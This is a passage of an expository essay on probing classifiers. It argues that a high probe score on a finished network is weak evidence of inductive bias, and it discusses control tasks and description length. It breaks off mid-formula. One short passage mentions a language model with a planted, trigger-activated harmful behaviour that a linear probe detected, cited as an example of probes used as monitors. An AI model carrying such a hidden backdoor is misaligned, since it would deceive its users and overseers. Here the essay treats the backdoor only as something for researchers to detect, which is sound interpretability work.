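# What probing a fully trained network does and does not reveal about its inductive bias

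## Probes, trained networks and inductive bias

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of an input from a neural network's internal activity. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to work on word embeddings from around 2015 and says its main motive is that neural networks are opaque. A network that learns a task from raw examples has no labelled component for grammar, for example, that researchers could inspect directly. Researchers usually probe networks that have finished training. When a probe predicts a property well, they tend to conclude that the network has learned it, and some also treat the result as a sign of the network's inductive bias, meaning what it was prone to learn in the first place. A good probe score is much weaker evidence about that bias than it seems.

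### Layers, representations and checkpoints

A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and outputs a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. It is a vector and can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry (768 in the standard version of BERT, a much-studied early language model).

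Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate vector for every token at every layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector at any layer as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. This matters for probing because information that an early layer wrote can still be there many layers later, whether or not any later computation uses it.

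A language model's weights start out random. During training, the network predicts the next token of a text, and an algorithm called an optimiser nudges every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This repeats over a huge body of text. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in this process. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) studies how linguistic features develop, using 19 checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000, from Pythia, an open family of language models built for research. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, points out that even companies that open up a model's internals rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large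 model is rarer still. This scarcity is probably one reason why most probes are final probes, which researchers apply only to the network at the end of training.

Many networks are trained in two stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on a large body of data and a generic task such as predicting the next token. Fine-tuning then trains the resulting weights further, usually on a smaller dataset with a narrower purpose. For instance, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) pretrained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, then fine-tuned it on a small dataset in which the correct output was the gravitational force on a planet.

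### How a linear probe works

A probe predicts a feature, which here means a property of the input, such as the colour of an object or the tense of a verb. (Barez and colleagues, like many who study the insides of networks, use the word for a geometric structure in the space of activations.) Another such feature is the number of an upcoming verb, singular or plural. After the words "The keys to the old cabinet", an English verb has to be plural, although the nearest noun is singular. Wang and colleagues probed for this feature in Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers and roughly 410 million weights. They used 29,985 sentences, each with one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and its verb.

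1. Freeze the network. Its weights stay as they are, and from here on only the probe learns.
2. Feed the network each sentence up to the verb, and record *h*, the representation of the last token at one chosen layer. Pair each *h* with its label, singular or plural.
3. On 23,987 of the sentences, fit the classifier softmax(*Wh* + *b*). Here *W* is a matrix with one row per label and one column per entry of *h*, and *b* holds one number per label. *Wh* + *b* gives each label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Fitting means adjusting *W* and *b* so that the correct labels get as much probability as possible.
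4. Score the probe on the other 5,998 sentences, none of which has the same opening words as a sentence used for fitting.

With two labels the formula becomes simpler. Write *w*ₛ and *w*ₚ for the rows of *W* that belong to singular and plural, and *b*ₛ and *b*ₚ for the matching entries of *b*. The probability of "plural" is then

1 / (1 + exp(−[(*w*ₚ − *w*ₛ)·*h* + *b*ₚ − *b*ₛ])),

so the prediction depends only on how far *h* lies along a single direction, *w*ₚ − *w*ₛ. This is what makes the probe linear: it cuts the space of representations in two with a flat boundary. If the cut sorts new sentences better than chance, the feature is decodable from that layer.

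In Pythia-410M, the probe's accuracy rises to 0.93 after about 1,000 training steps. Always answering "plural" would score 0.669, because about two thirds of the verbs are plural. A rule that looks only at the identity of the last token scores 0.847, about eight percentage points less than the probe. The rule presumably does this well because the last noun in sentences chosen this way so often differs in number from the verb that it can be used to predict the verb's number.

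Two other tools work on the same vectors. One is ablation, which removes part of a representation and lets the network finish its computation to show how the output changes. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) find the few directions in BERT's representations that separate singular from plural subjects and set the vector's coordinates along them to zero.

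A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions without labels and rewrites a representation as a sum of the few that are active. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the small model Pythia-70M. They used 32 times as many directions as the representation has entries and found several that are active on plural nouns.

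### Inductive bias

A finite set of examples never determines how to label cases outside it. Suppose objects differ only in three yes-or-no properties, so that there are eight possible objects, and a learner has seen the correct label, A or B, for six of them. There are four ways to label the remaining two, all consistent with the data. If the four are equally likely, every guessing strategy gets half of the unseen labels right on average.

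The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, extends this to learning in general. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that, averaged over all possible problems with two labels, every learner reaches 50% accuracy on examples it has not seen. A learner that beats chance on some problems therefore does worse than chance on others, and how it fills in what the data leave open determines which problems it is good at. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond agreement with the examples. They prefer a broader usage, but Mitchell's is the one that matters for probing. In this sense, a learning system's inductive bias is whatever makes training tend to end at one function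 rather than another that fits the same data equally well.

Learning can still work in practice despite the theorem. Goldblum and colleagues argue that the theorem's average is mostly over labellings with no pattern, while real datasets are full of regularities and compress well. A single learner with a bias towards simple patterns will therefore do well on many real problems.

An invented example shows how one could observe a preference. A network learns to sort pictures into classes A and B. Every A in the training set is a red circle and every B is a blue square, so colour and shape predict the label equally well.

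| Object | Label in training | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | A | A | A |
| Blue square | B | B | B |
| Red square | absent | A | B |
| Blue circle | absent | B | A |

Only the last two rows can distinguish the two rules, because both rules give the same answers for red circles and blue squares, whether or not the network was trained on them. A network that puts red squares in A and blue circles in B has generalised by colour, and one that does the reverse has generalised by shape. Other outcomes are possible. For example, a network could put anything red or round in A. Since a single run might be a fluke, one would train the network many times from different random weights and count the outcomes.

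*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) applies this kind of test to grammar. It reports on transformers trained to turn past-tense sentences into the present tense, a task McCoy and colleagues had introduced earlier. In the training sentences that called for a present-tense verb, the subject had no phrase attached to it, so a rule of agreeing with the subject and a rule of agreeing with the most recent noun gave the same answers. The test set included sentences such as "My newt near the elephants ran", where the first rule gives "runs" and the second gives "run". The transformers systematically made the verb agree with the most recent noun.

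### Two meanings of the term

That experiment measured a property of the learning set-up: the architecture (how the layers connect), the way of choosing the initial weights, and the optimiser. The inductive bias of such a set-up, when training starts from scratch, is the learner's bias. A network that has already been through training also has an inductive bias, because it too will generalise in one way and not another when someone trains it on something new. This is the representation's bias. Vafa and colleagues use the term in this second sense. They define a foundation model, a large pretrained network meant for reuse on many tasks, as a learning algorithm in its own right, which takes in a dataset and returns a prediction function. (The test they build on this definition has the name "inductive bias probe", but it works by training the network further, and it is not a probe in Belinkov's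 sense.)

The learner's bias and the representation's bias can favour different features. Networks of a certain architecture, trained from scratch on the red circles and blue squares, might nearly always settle on colour. But if we first pretrain the same architecture to name shapes regardless of colour, and then fine-tune it on the red circles and blue squares, it may well settle on shape. The architecture, optimiser and ambiguous data are the same in both cases, and only the starting weights differ. The representation's bias therefore depends on both the learner's bias and everything the network has trained on so far.

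Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3, a large pretrained language model, favours simple number sequences over complicated ones, and that GPT models with random weights do too. In the untrained models, the preference can only come from the architecture and the initial weights. In GPT-3, it could come from those, from the training text, or from both, and testing GPT-3 alone would not show which.

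The term "inductive bias" is used both for what one round of training favoured and for what the next round will build on, so it is easy to establish something about one and then assert it of the other. This mistake is easier to make with probes of a fully trained network than with most other methods, because the network is the outcome of one round and the possible starting point of another. A single score can therefore seem to measure both.

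### What people infer from a final probe

Training favours a feature if, when the data would allow a network to use either that feature or a rival, as with colour and shape, it tends to produce a function that relies on that feature and not on the rival. A final probe examines one network, and the data that produced it may have left no such choice, so the probe's success does not by itself show that training favoured the feature.

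Ordinary English text contains many sentences like the one about the keys and the cabinet, and a language model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would keep getting them wrong. Training on such text favours agreement with the subject, so the fact that a probe can recover the correct verb number from Pythia-410M is compatible with a learner's bias towards the nearest noun. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* found that bias when the training data fit both rules, but the models and tasks differ, so the two results neither confirm nor contradict each other. The problem is clearer in the invented example. A network that sorts by colour may also represent shape, so a probe for shape could score well on a network that would put every red square in A.

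Belinkov found that researchers take a good probe score as evidence of how good a representation is, how readable its information is, or even how the network does its original task, often without defining these terms. According to Barez and colleagues, a probe can legitimately be used to establish that information is present, compare layers, and suggest hypotheses for other methods to test, but it cannot show that the network uses the information.

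For some purposes, it is enough to know that information is present in a network. Barez and colleagues describe a language model in which researchers had planted a hidden harmful behaviour, set off by a trigger in the input. A linear detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Someone using the detector as an alarm doesn't need to know why the information is there, as long as it stays there.

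Predicting how a network will generalise takes more evidence than a probe provides. A developer who finds that the picture classifier represents shape, and concludes that it will handle blue circles correctly, could be wrong. Someone who plans to fine-tune the network needs to know the representation's bias, while someone who plans to train a successor from scratch, perhaps on new data, needs to know the learner's bias. Saphra argues that looking only at finished models cannot explain why they work as they do, and adds that small events early in training can permanently affect a model. If so, a probe may not find the same thing in a second network trained with the same recipe.

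## Why the same final probe score fits many training histories

A probe score describes a network at one moment, and networks can reach the same score through different training histories. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra uses this point to criticize the habit of studying only the finished network and explaining whatever turns up there as if its purpose were obvious. She compares this to how Europeans for centuries thought a bird that fed a cuckoo chick was a generous host, until an account of how cuckoos evolved showed that the bird was being tricked. Although her own published probing studies of finished networks had results that seemed intuitive, she concludes that finding a feature in a finished network is "hardly informative" about its inductive bias without other evidence.

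Saphra does not dismiss probes. She cites Lovering and colleagues, who learned more about the fine-tuned network by measuring how easily a feature could be extracted before fine-tuning and analyzing the fine-tuning data than they would have by probing the network at the end.

Saphra borrows four categories from biology for the structures people find in trained networks. Like the human tailbone, a structure may be vestigial, having lost a function it had earlier in training. It may depend on something that had to develop before it, as a complex eye depends on light sensing. It may compete with another structure, as a keen sense of smell can leave an animal with poorer sight. Or it may be a side effect that never had a function, like much of our DNA.

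She nearly made this mistake in her own research. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds, and the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. The team suspected that training runs were getting stuck in one cluster or another. But the same clusters would have appeared if one were just an earlier stage on the way to the other, and then the team would have found only that some runs are slow. They settled the question with checkpoints, which showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

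In her 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra describes a researcher who studies a finished network and finds a neuron that is active when the model is about to write French. The researcher may even get more French by increasing the neuron's activity, and still not know why training produced it. Saphra thinks we need that explanation to predict how the model will behave in future.

### Histories that can end in the same score

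The feature may have been readable before training began. Most English words have a usual part of speech, so a classifier can score well by memorising each word's usual label. In the English data of *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020), a word's part of speech carries 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A classifier given only the word's identity, without its sentence or a pretrained network, reduces this to 0.64 bits, removing about 82% of the uncertainty. One given BERT's representation reduces it to 0.23 bits, removing about 94%. A network with random weights normally gives different words different vectors, so a probe could achieve much of a good part-of-speech score before the network is trained. This is why *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which follows Pythia through its checkpoints, also fits a probe at step 0.

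Sometimes the training data largely determine what a successful model learns. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits. The models handled numbers in blocks of three digits, so each block of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000 (the remainder after division by 1,000), including any carry. Linear probes on the number embeddings, the starting vectors of the number tokens, could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly with either of the two optimisers tested. When the models learned to add in base 15 instead, the probes succeeded for 3, 5 and 15. When every number fitted into a single block, so that the task no longer involved remainders, the probes stayed near chance.

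A probe can even score well on a feature that the network does not represent, as long as the network represents something that accompanies it. For example, a shape probe would score perfectly on a network that represents only colour if the researcher fitted and tested the probe on the red circles and blue squares alone. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that this is hard to avoid, because a classifier almost always uses a feature that correlates with its label. In Saphra's example from language, words that are close in a sentence's grammatical structure tend to have similar representations, which could mean that the network tracks grammar. But "football" and "match" also often occur together, and a network that tracked only co-occurrence might show the same pattern.

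Some structures are useful early in training and remain after they stop being useful. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied neurons that respond much more strongly to one class of image than to the rest. In the early and intermediate layers of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, this selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and fell over the next few. By the end of training, switching off the most selective neurons did less harm than switching off random ones. Penalising selectivity from the start of training made the final networks significantly less accurate, while penalising it only from epoch 5 onwards made little difference.

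In the Quanta interview, Saphra uses class-selective neurons as an example of a vestigial property and says that preventing them from developing improves performance. Ranadive and colleagues' results support the claim that these neurons are vestigial, but in the network they studied, preventing them from developing from the start of training did harm. Earlier work on a smaller network found that reducing selectivity did little harm and sometimes helped. None of these studies relied on a probe, but a probe for a class should easily detect a neuron selective for that class, whether or not the network still needs it.

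The last case is a feature that the network learned late, against its inductive bias. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the label was the product of ten of the entries (the target feature), and the product of four other entries (the spurious feature) matched the label in 90% of the examples. The spurious feature is much easier to learn, and its presence slowed the learning of the target feature. Yet even when the two features agreed in 99% of the examples, the networks eventually fitted the target feature perfectly.

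Qiu and colleagues also refitted the last layer to predict each feature in turn, which amounts to a linear probe. The spurious feature remained decodable after the networks had learned the target feature. Someone who probed only the finished networks would find both features and could not tell which one the networks had taken up more readily. (The order is not always this clear. With another family of functions, the networks learned the two features side by side.)

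### The inference as a likelihood ratio

These cases matter because each is a way for a feature to be decodable without training having favoured it. Bayes' rule shows how much that weakens the inference:

odds of "favoured" after the probe = odds before × P(decodable | favoured) / P(decodable | not favoured)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the probe result should hardly change anyone's mind, however high the score. The numbers in the following table are invented, and each row starts from even odds, a 50% probability that training favoured the feature.

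| Observation | Probability if favoured | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "favoured" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is decodable | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| The feature is not decodable | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Networks trained on data that fit both the feature and a rival mostly generalise by the feature | 90% | 15% | 6 | 86% |

The successful probe raises the probability that training favours the feature by about four percentage points. The result of the experiment with ambiguous data is six times as likely if training favours the feature as if it doesn't, so that result alone raises the probability to 86%. Adding the probe result would raise it only to about 88%, assuming the two results are independent once we know whether training favours the feature.

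The probe result is weak evidence here mainly because 80% of the features that training did not favour are decodable anyway. If that figure were only 10%, the same result would raise a 50% probability that training favoured the feature to about 90%. A final probe can therefore be strong evidence, but only for someone with grounds to think that the feature would probably not be decodable if training had not favoured it. Those grounds have to come from something other than the probe score, such as a low score on the untrained network.

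### What a perfect probe would find

Pimentel and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why so many features are decodable. Write *T* for the feature, *S* for the sentence and *R* for the network's representations of that sentence. The information that *R* carries about *T* is

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*),

where H(*T*) is the uncertainty about *T* in bits, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *R*.

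The network computes *R* from *S*, and no computation can add information about *T* that its input lacks, so I(*T*; *R*) is at most I(*T*; *S*). If the network never gives two different sentences the same representations, one could in principle recover the sentence from *R*, and I(*T*; *R*) therefore equals I(*T*; *S*). This assumption is mild, since even random vectors would practically never coincide.

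Because BERT gives different sentences different representations, those representations hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. The same is true of a network with random weights if it also keeps sentences distinct. A probe with unlimited capacity and unlimited labelled examples could recover the sentence from either network, compute its grammar, and get the same score. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a perfect probe therefore provides insights about language rather than about the representations.

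Probe scores are informative about a network because real probes are limited. A linear probe succeeds only if the information lies along suitable directions, so its score depends on how the network has arranged the information in its input. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and urge others to define it rigorously, though they do not attempt to do so themselves. They advise using the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of the information present. That is sensible for measuring information but the wrong approach for studying inductive bias, because the better the probe, the closer its score comes to a quantity that is the same for every network that keeps its inputs distinct.

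### When the probe fails

A failed probe is more informative if probes rarely miss a feature that is there. The invented numbers in the table are based on that assumption, and with them a failed probe lowers the probability from 50% to 20%.

Pimentel and colleagues' results for Turkish show how a probe can miss information that a representation contains. A classifier that used BERT's representations left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, while one that used fastText, whose word vectors ignore the sentence, left only 0.23. In principle, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information as fastText's, because BERT's vector for a word in a sentence determines which word it is. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the finite number of examples used to fit the classifiers. If a probe misses half of the features it should find, failure becomes common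 under both hypotheses (52.5% and 60% in the invented example), so a failure lowers the probability of "favoured" only to about 47%.

Information can also be present in a form that a linear probe cannot use. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, on ordinary web text. Its number embeddings have a clear pattern that repeats every ten numbers, and the pattern is stronger than in a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe for a number's last digit does no better than chance, because embeddings of numbers with the same last digit vary so much that the ten groups overlap. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe can score near chance however strong the repeating pattern is.

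Third, the network may have learned a feature readily and later replaced it with something that worked better, as in Saphra's category of competing structures. In ResNet-50, the selectivity of individual neurons declined but did not disappear. If it had disappeared, probing the final network would not have shown how quickly it had developed.

### Does agreement between models reveal a shared bias?

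Saphra grants that static analysis can establish that a neuron responds to a property, or that some information remains accessible in a model, without examining the model's training history. She also concedes that observing training is not enough to support causal claims, which require interventions.

A bolder defence of studying finished networks is that if separately trained models with different architectures end up with similar representations, perhaps the similarity reveals a bias they all share. The best-known evidence for such convergence comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. They then found each item's nearest neighbours in each model and scored pairs of models by the share of neighbours they had in common. Language models that were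 better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. Huh and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, though the highest score they report is only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether that is a lot.

Their explanation of the trend only partly concerns inductive bias. They suggest that deep networks prefer simple solutions, and that larger networks do so more strongly, which would be an inductive bias. But they also suggest that few representations work for a great many tasks and data points at once, and that larger models are better at finding the best one. Neither of these last two suggestions involves a preference among functions that fit the data equally well.

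In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested how shared data and similar tasks affect the similarity of models' representations. They trained pairs of models and varied how many training examples the two had in common, or how similar their tasks were. In one experiment, each image contained a coloured shape and a digit. Two networks could train on identical images, with one learning to name the shape and the other the digit, or with both learning to name the shape, digit and colour. In nearly all the models and datasets they tried, more overlap of either kind went with more similar representations, and the effect was strongest when both data and task overlapped.

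Large language models overlap heavily in training data and objective. Many train on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and nearly all learn to predict the next token. We should expect them to resemble one another whether or not they share a bias, so convergence is another observation whose likelihood ratio is close to one.

A defender could reply that vision models and language models share neither data nor objective. They do share a subject, since captions describe pictures, and researchers disagree about how similar the two kinds of model really are:

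- Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, while agreement about which items are neighbours remained.
- Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the pool of possible neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not fine detail.
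- *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes both results. It argues that the way Gröger and colleagues corrected for searching over many layers can itself remove signs of overall convergence. It also traces the drop that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to the fact that ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a larger pool.
- *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures in this debate differ in what they compare, and not only in how local they are.

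So the extent of convergence is unsettled, and even complete convergence would not answer the question about bias. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that one can read the convergence hypothesis modestly, as the claim that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. On that reading, the similarity between models could come entirely from the data.

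Similar representations do not guarantee similar computation either. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models from eight families on reasoning problems. They trained a probe to predict from one model's representations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to other models. Its predictions were right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. But removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers.

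They also found that pairs of untrained models were more alike (0.864 on a scale from 0 to 1) than pairs of trained ones (0.612). If that is right, some of the resemblance between finished models was there before training. The figures need some caution because Gröger and colleagues showed that this similarity measure is inflated when representations have many entries and the sample is small.

When learners are trained on the same data, differences between them reveal more about their inductive bias than agreement does. Fu and colleagues trained several architectures on the same 10 billion tokens of web text with the same optimiser. A linear probe for a number's last digit scored 72 on the transformer's embeddings and near 0 on the LSTM's, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Adding residual connections, which let a layer add to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, helped make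 the digit readable from the LSTM's embeddings too. These final probe scores reveal something about the learners' bias because the comparison rules out the data as the source of the difference. The probes still measure only what is easy to read from the embeddings, and the models might generalise differently, or alike, for other reasons.

### Claims that a final probe can support

The following table assumes a well-fitted probe and a single finished network.

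| Claim | Does a final probe support it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor can detect the feature in this network | Yes, for inputs like those in the probe's test set | New tests if the network or its inputs change |
| The feature is linearly decodable at a given layer | Yes | Nothing further |
| The feature is easier to read at one layer than at another | Yes, if the probes and data are the same | Nothing further |
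| The network represents the feature itself, not something that accompanies it | Only partly | Test inputs in which the two come apart |
| Training made the feature decodable | No | A comparison with the untrained network |
| The network learned the feature early, or before a rival | No | Checkpoints |
| The network uses the feature | No | Ablation or another intervention |
| The learner's bias favours the feature | Very weakly | Training from scratch on data that fit both the feature and a rival |
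| The representation's bias favours the feature | Weakly | Further training on data that fit both |
| A low score means the information is absent | No | More probe data, other layers and other kinds of probe |

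## Fitting a probe and checking that the probe did not do the work

Even a well-fitted probe learns from its labelled examples, so part of its score may come from what it memorises or works out from them. The best known of several checks for this come from two papers published in 2019 and 2020.

### The procedure

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed two open language models that reason in writing before they answer. They copied the vector of each reasoning token into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Their probe had to predict that outcome from the vector alone.

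The researcher first chooses a layer and a token to read. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's representation can reflect the whole sentence, so *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses that token. For features of a single word, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) uses the word's last token. Picking whichever layer scores best on the test set would exaggerate the result. The researcher can instead choose the layer on separate data or report every layer tried, as Mehrafarin and Konstas do for their three.

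The usual alternative to a linear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes the vector through one or more hidden layers of its own and can therefore detect combinations that a linear probe misses. Barez and colleagues advise using the least expressive probe unless there is a good reason to use a more complex one. Fitting both can show whether the added complexity helps. When Li and Subramani probed 25 language models for the grammatical form of words, such as tense and number, an MLP did no better than a linear probe, which suggests that this information is linearly accessible.

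A random split between training and test examples is often not good enough. Vectors from the same chain of reasoning resemble each other, so Mehrafarin and Konstas split their data by question, not by vector, into five groups, and tested each group with a probe trained on the other four. A probe trained on words may memorise the label of "keys" and then be tested on "keys" again. If the sentences are built from templates, it may learn to recognise the template. The probe in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) was supposed to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, but it could have relied on length, because the median question had 248 characters and the median request only 113. The remedy was to select requests whose lengths matched those of the questions.

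The probe also needs some restraint, because a vector with thousands of entries offers many accidental ways to fit a small set of labels. The usual method, L2 regularisation, adds a penalty for large weights. Fitting the probe then means minimising

−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ) + α‖*w*‖²,

where the sum runs over the *N* training examples, *y*ᵢ is the label of vector *h*ᵢ, ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried eight values of α between 0.0001 and 1,000 and chose among them using only training data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which had only 784 examples with 2,048 entries each, first reduces every vector to the 16 directions along which the vectors vary most.

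A probe's score means little without a baseline. The minimum baseline is chance, or the share of the most common label if the labels are unbalanced. A more demanding one is a classifier trained on the input text alone, without access to the network. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions was right 63.6% of the time, where chance was 10%. A classifier given only which words occurred in the text reached 54.6%, so the network's representation added nine percentage points rather than 54. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a similar baseline reached 73% where chance was 16.7%.

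*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence about the network only to the extent that it beats the strongest such baseline. That rule is sensible, but a probe that only matches the baseline shows that the feature was easy to get from the text, and the network may still have it.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise, which a text baseline does not do. They worked with ELMo, a 2018 language model with an embedding layer that ignores context and two further layers that use it. The real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has in its sentence.

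Hewitt and Liang built the control task by drawing one tag at random for each distinct word, with the same tag frequencies as in the real data. The word kept that tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be a preposition. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so the probe has to identify the word and memorize its tag. They trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

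| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at the real task but 21.6 points better at memorising arbitrary tags. Its high score on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents them. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way to restrain it, did not reliably improve selectivity.

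The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP often labelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs of plurals and of names. If so, the probe built a category that the representation did not contain in that form.

However, a simple probe is not always the right choice. In a task that required finding the word each word depends on grammatically, an MLP reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the simplest probe. The network may encode some information about sentence structure in a form that only the MLP can use. But the MLP also scored 93.0% on the matching control task, so its advantage is hard to interpret.

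Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With a linear probe for part of speech, ELMo's first contextual layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2 versus 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use it as a shortcut to predict part of speech.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with their claim that only the probe can learn a control task. If word identity is easier to read from one layer than another, the control score also depends on the representation. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running one control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe's control accuracy fell from 48.8% on GPT-2 to 35.8% on the random copy, and an MLP's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%.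 If control accuracy depended only on the probe, the scores should have stayed about the same.

Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same representation. Across layers or networks, lower selectivity might mean either that the feature is harder to read or that word identity is easier to read.

Selectivity also suits some features better than others. Li and Subramani found selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for grammatical form in most of the six languages they tested, but near zero for a word's dictionary form (the "walk" in "walked"). They conclude that the dictionary form relies entirely on memorisation. But a word nearly always has the same dictionary form wherever it occurs, just as it always has the same control label, so one would expect low selectivity for any feature of this kind. A linear probe could still read the dictionary form from the early layers with an accuracy of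 0.8 to 1.0.

A good control therefore has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe could use in that study. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data, vectors from early in the reasoning produced the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well by detecting each vector's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained one control probe on random labels fixed for each position, and another on the real labels shuffled among vectors at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the controls averaged 0.615 and 0.552 for one of the two models, while the real probe averaged 0.836.

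Many recent studies shuffle the labels, which is a different test. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), accuracy on a three-way task fell to 0.332 after shuffling, almost exactly chance. A probe of any size would do the same, because labels drawn separately for each example contain no pattern that carries over to new examples. Shuffling can expose a leak between training and test data or a mistake in the scoring, but it cannot measure how much a probe memorises about words. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) follows Hewitt and Liang in reporting selectivity but gives each benchmark question its own random answer, which amounts to shuffling unless the same question appears more than once.

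### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured how much effort it takes a probe to become accurate, as well as how accurate it gets. They used description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the representations. A shorter description length means that the feature is easier to learn, or more extractable.

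Suppose a sender has both the vectors and the labels, and a receiver has only the vectors. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability *p*, an efficient code can send that label in −log₂ *p* bits. The label takes one bit when *p* is 0.5, about 0.15 bits when *p* is 0.9, and 3.3 bits when *p* is 0.1, so a confident mistake makes the message longer.

The receiver doesn't have a trained probe at the start, and sending its weights would cost bits too. The online code gets round this by having both sides train the same probe as the labels arrive:

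1. The two sides agree on the type of probe, its random starting weights and the training algorithm.
2. The sender transmits a small first block of labels with no probe. With *K* possible labels, each costs log₂ *K* bits.
3. Both sides train a probe on that block. They end up with identical probes, because everything about the training is the same.
4. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block, and both sides then train a new probe on all the labels sent so far. They repeat this until no labels are left.

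If the blocks end at examples *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₛ, and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ examples, the total is

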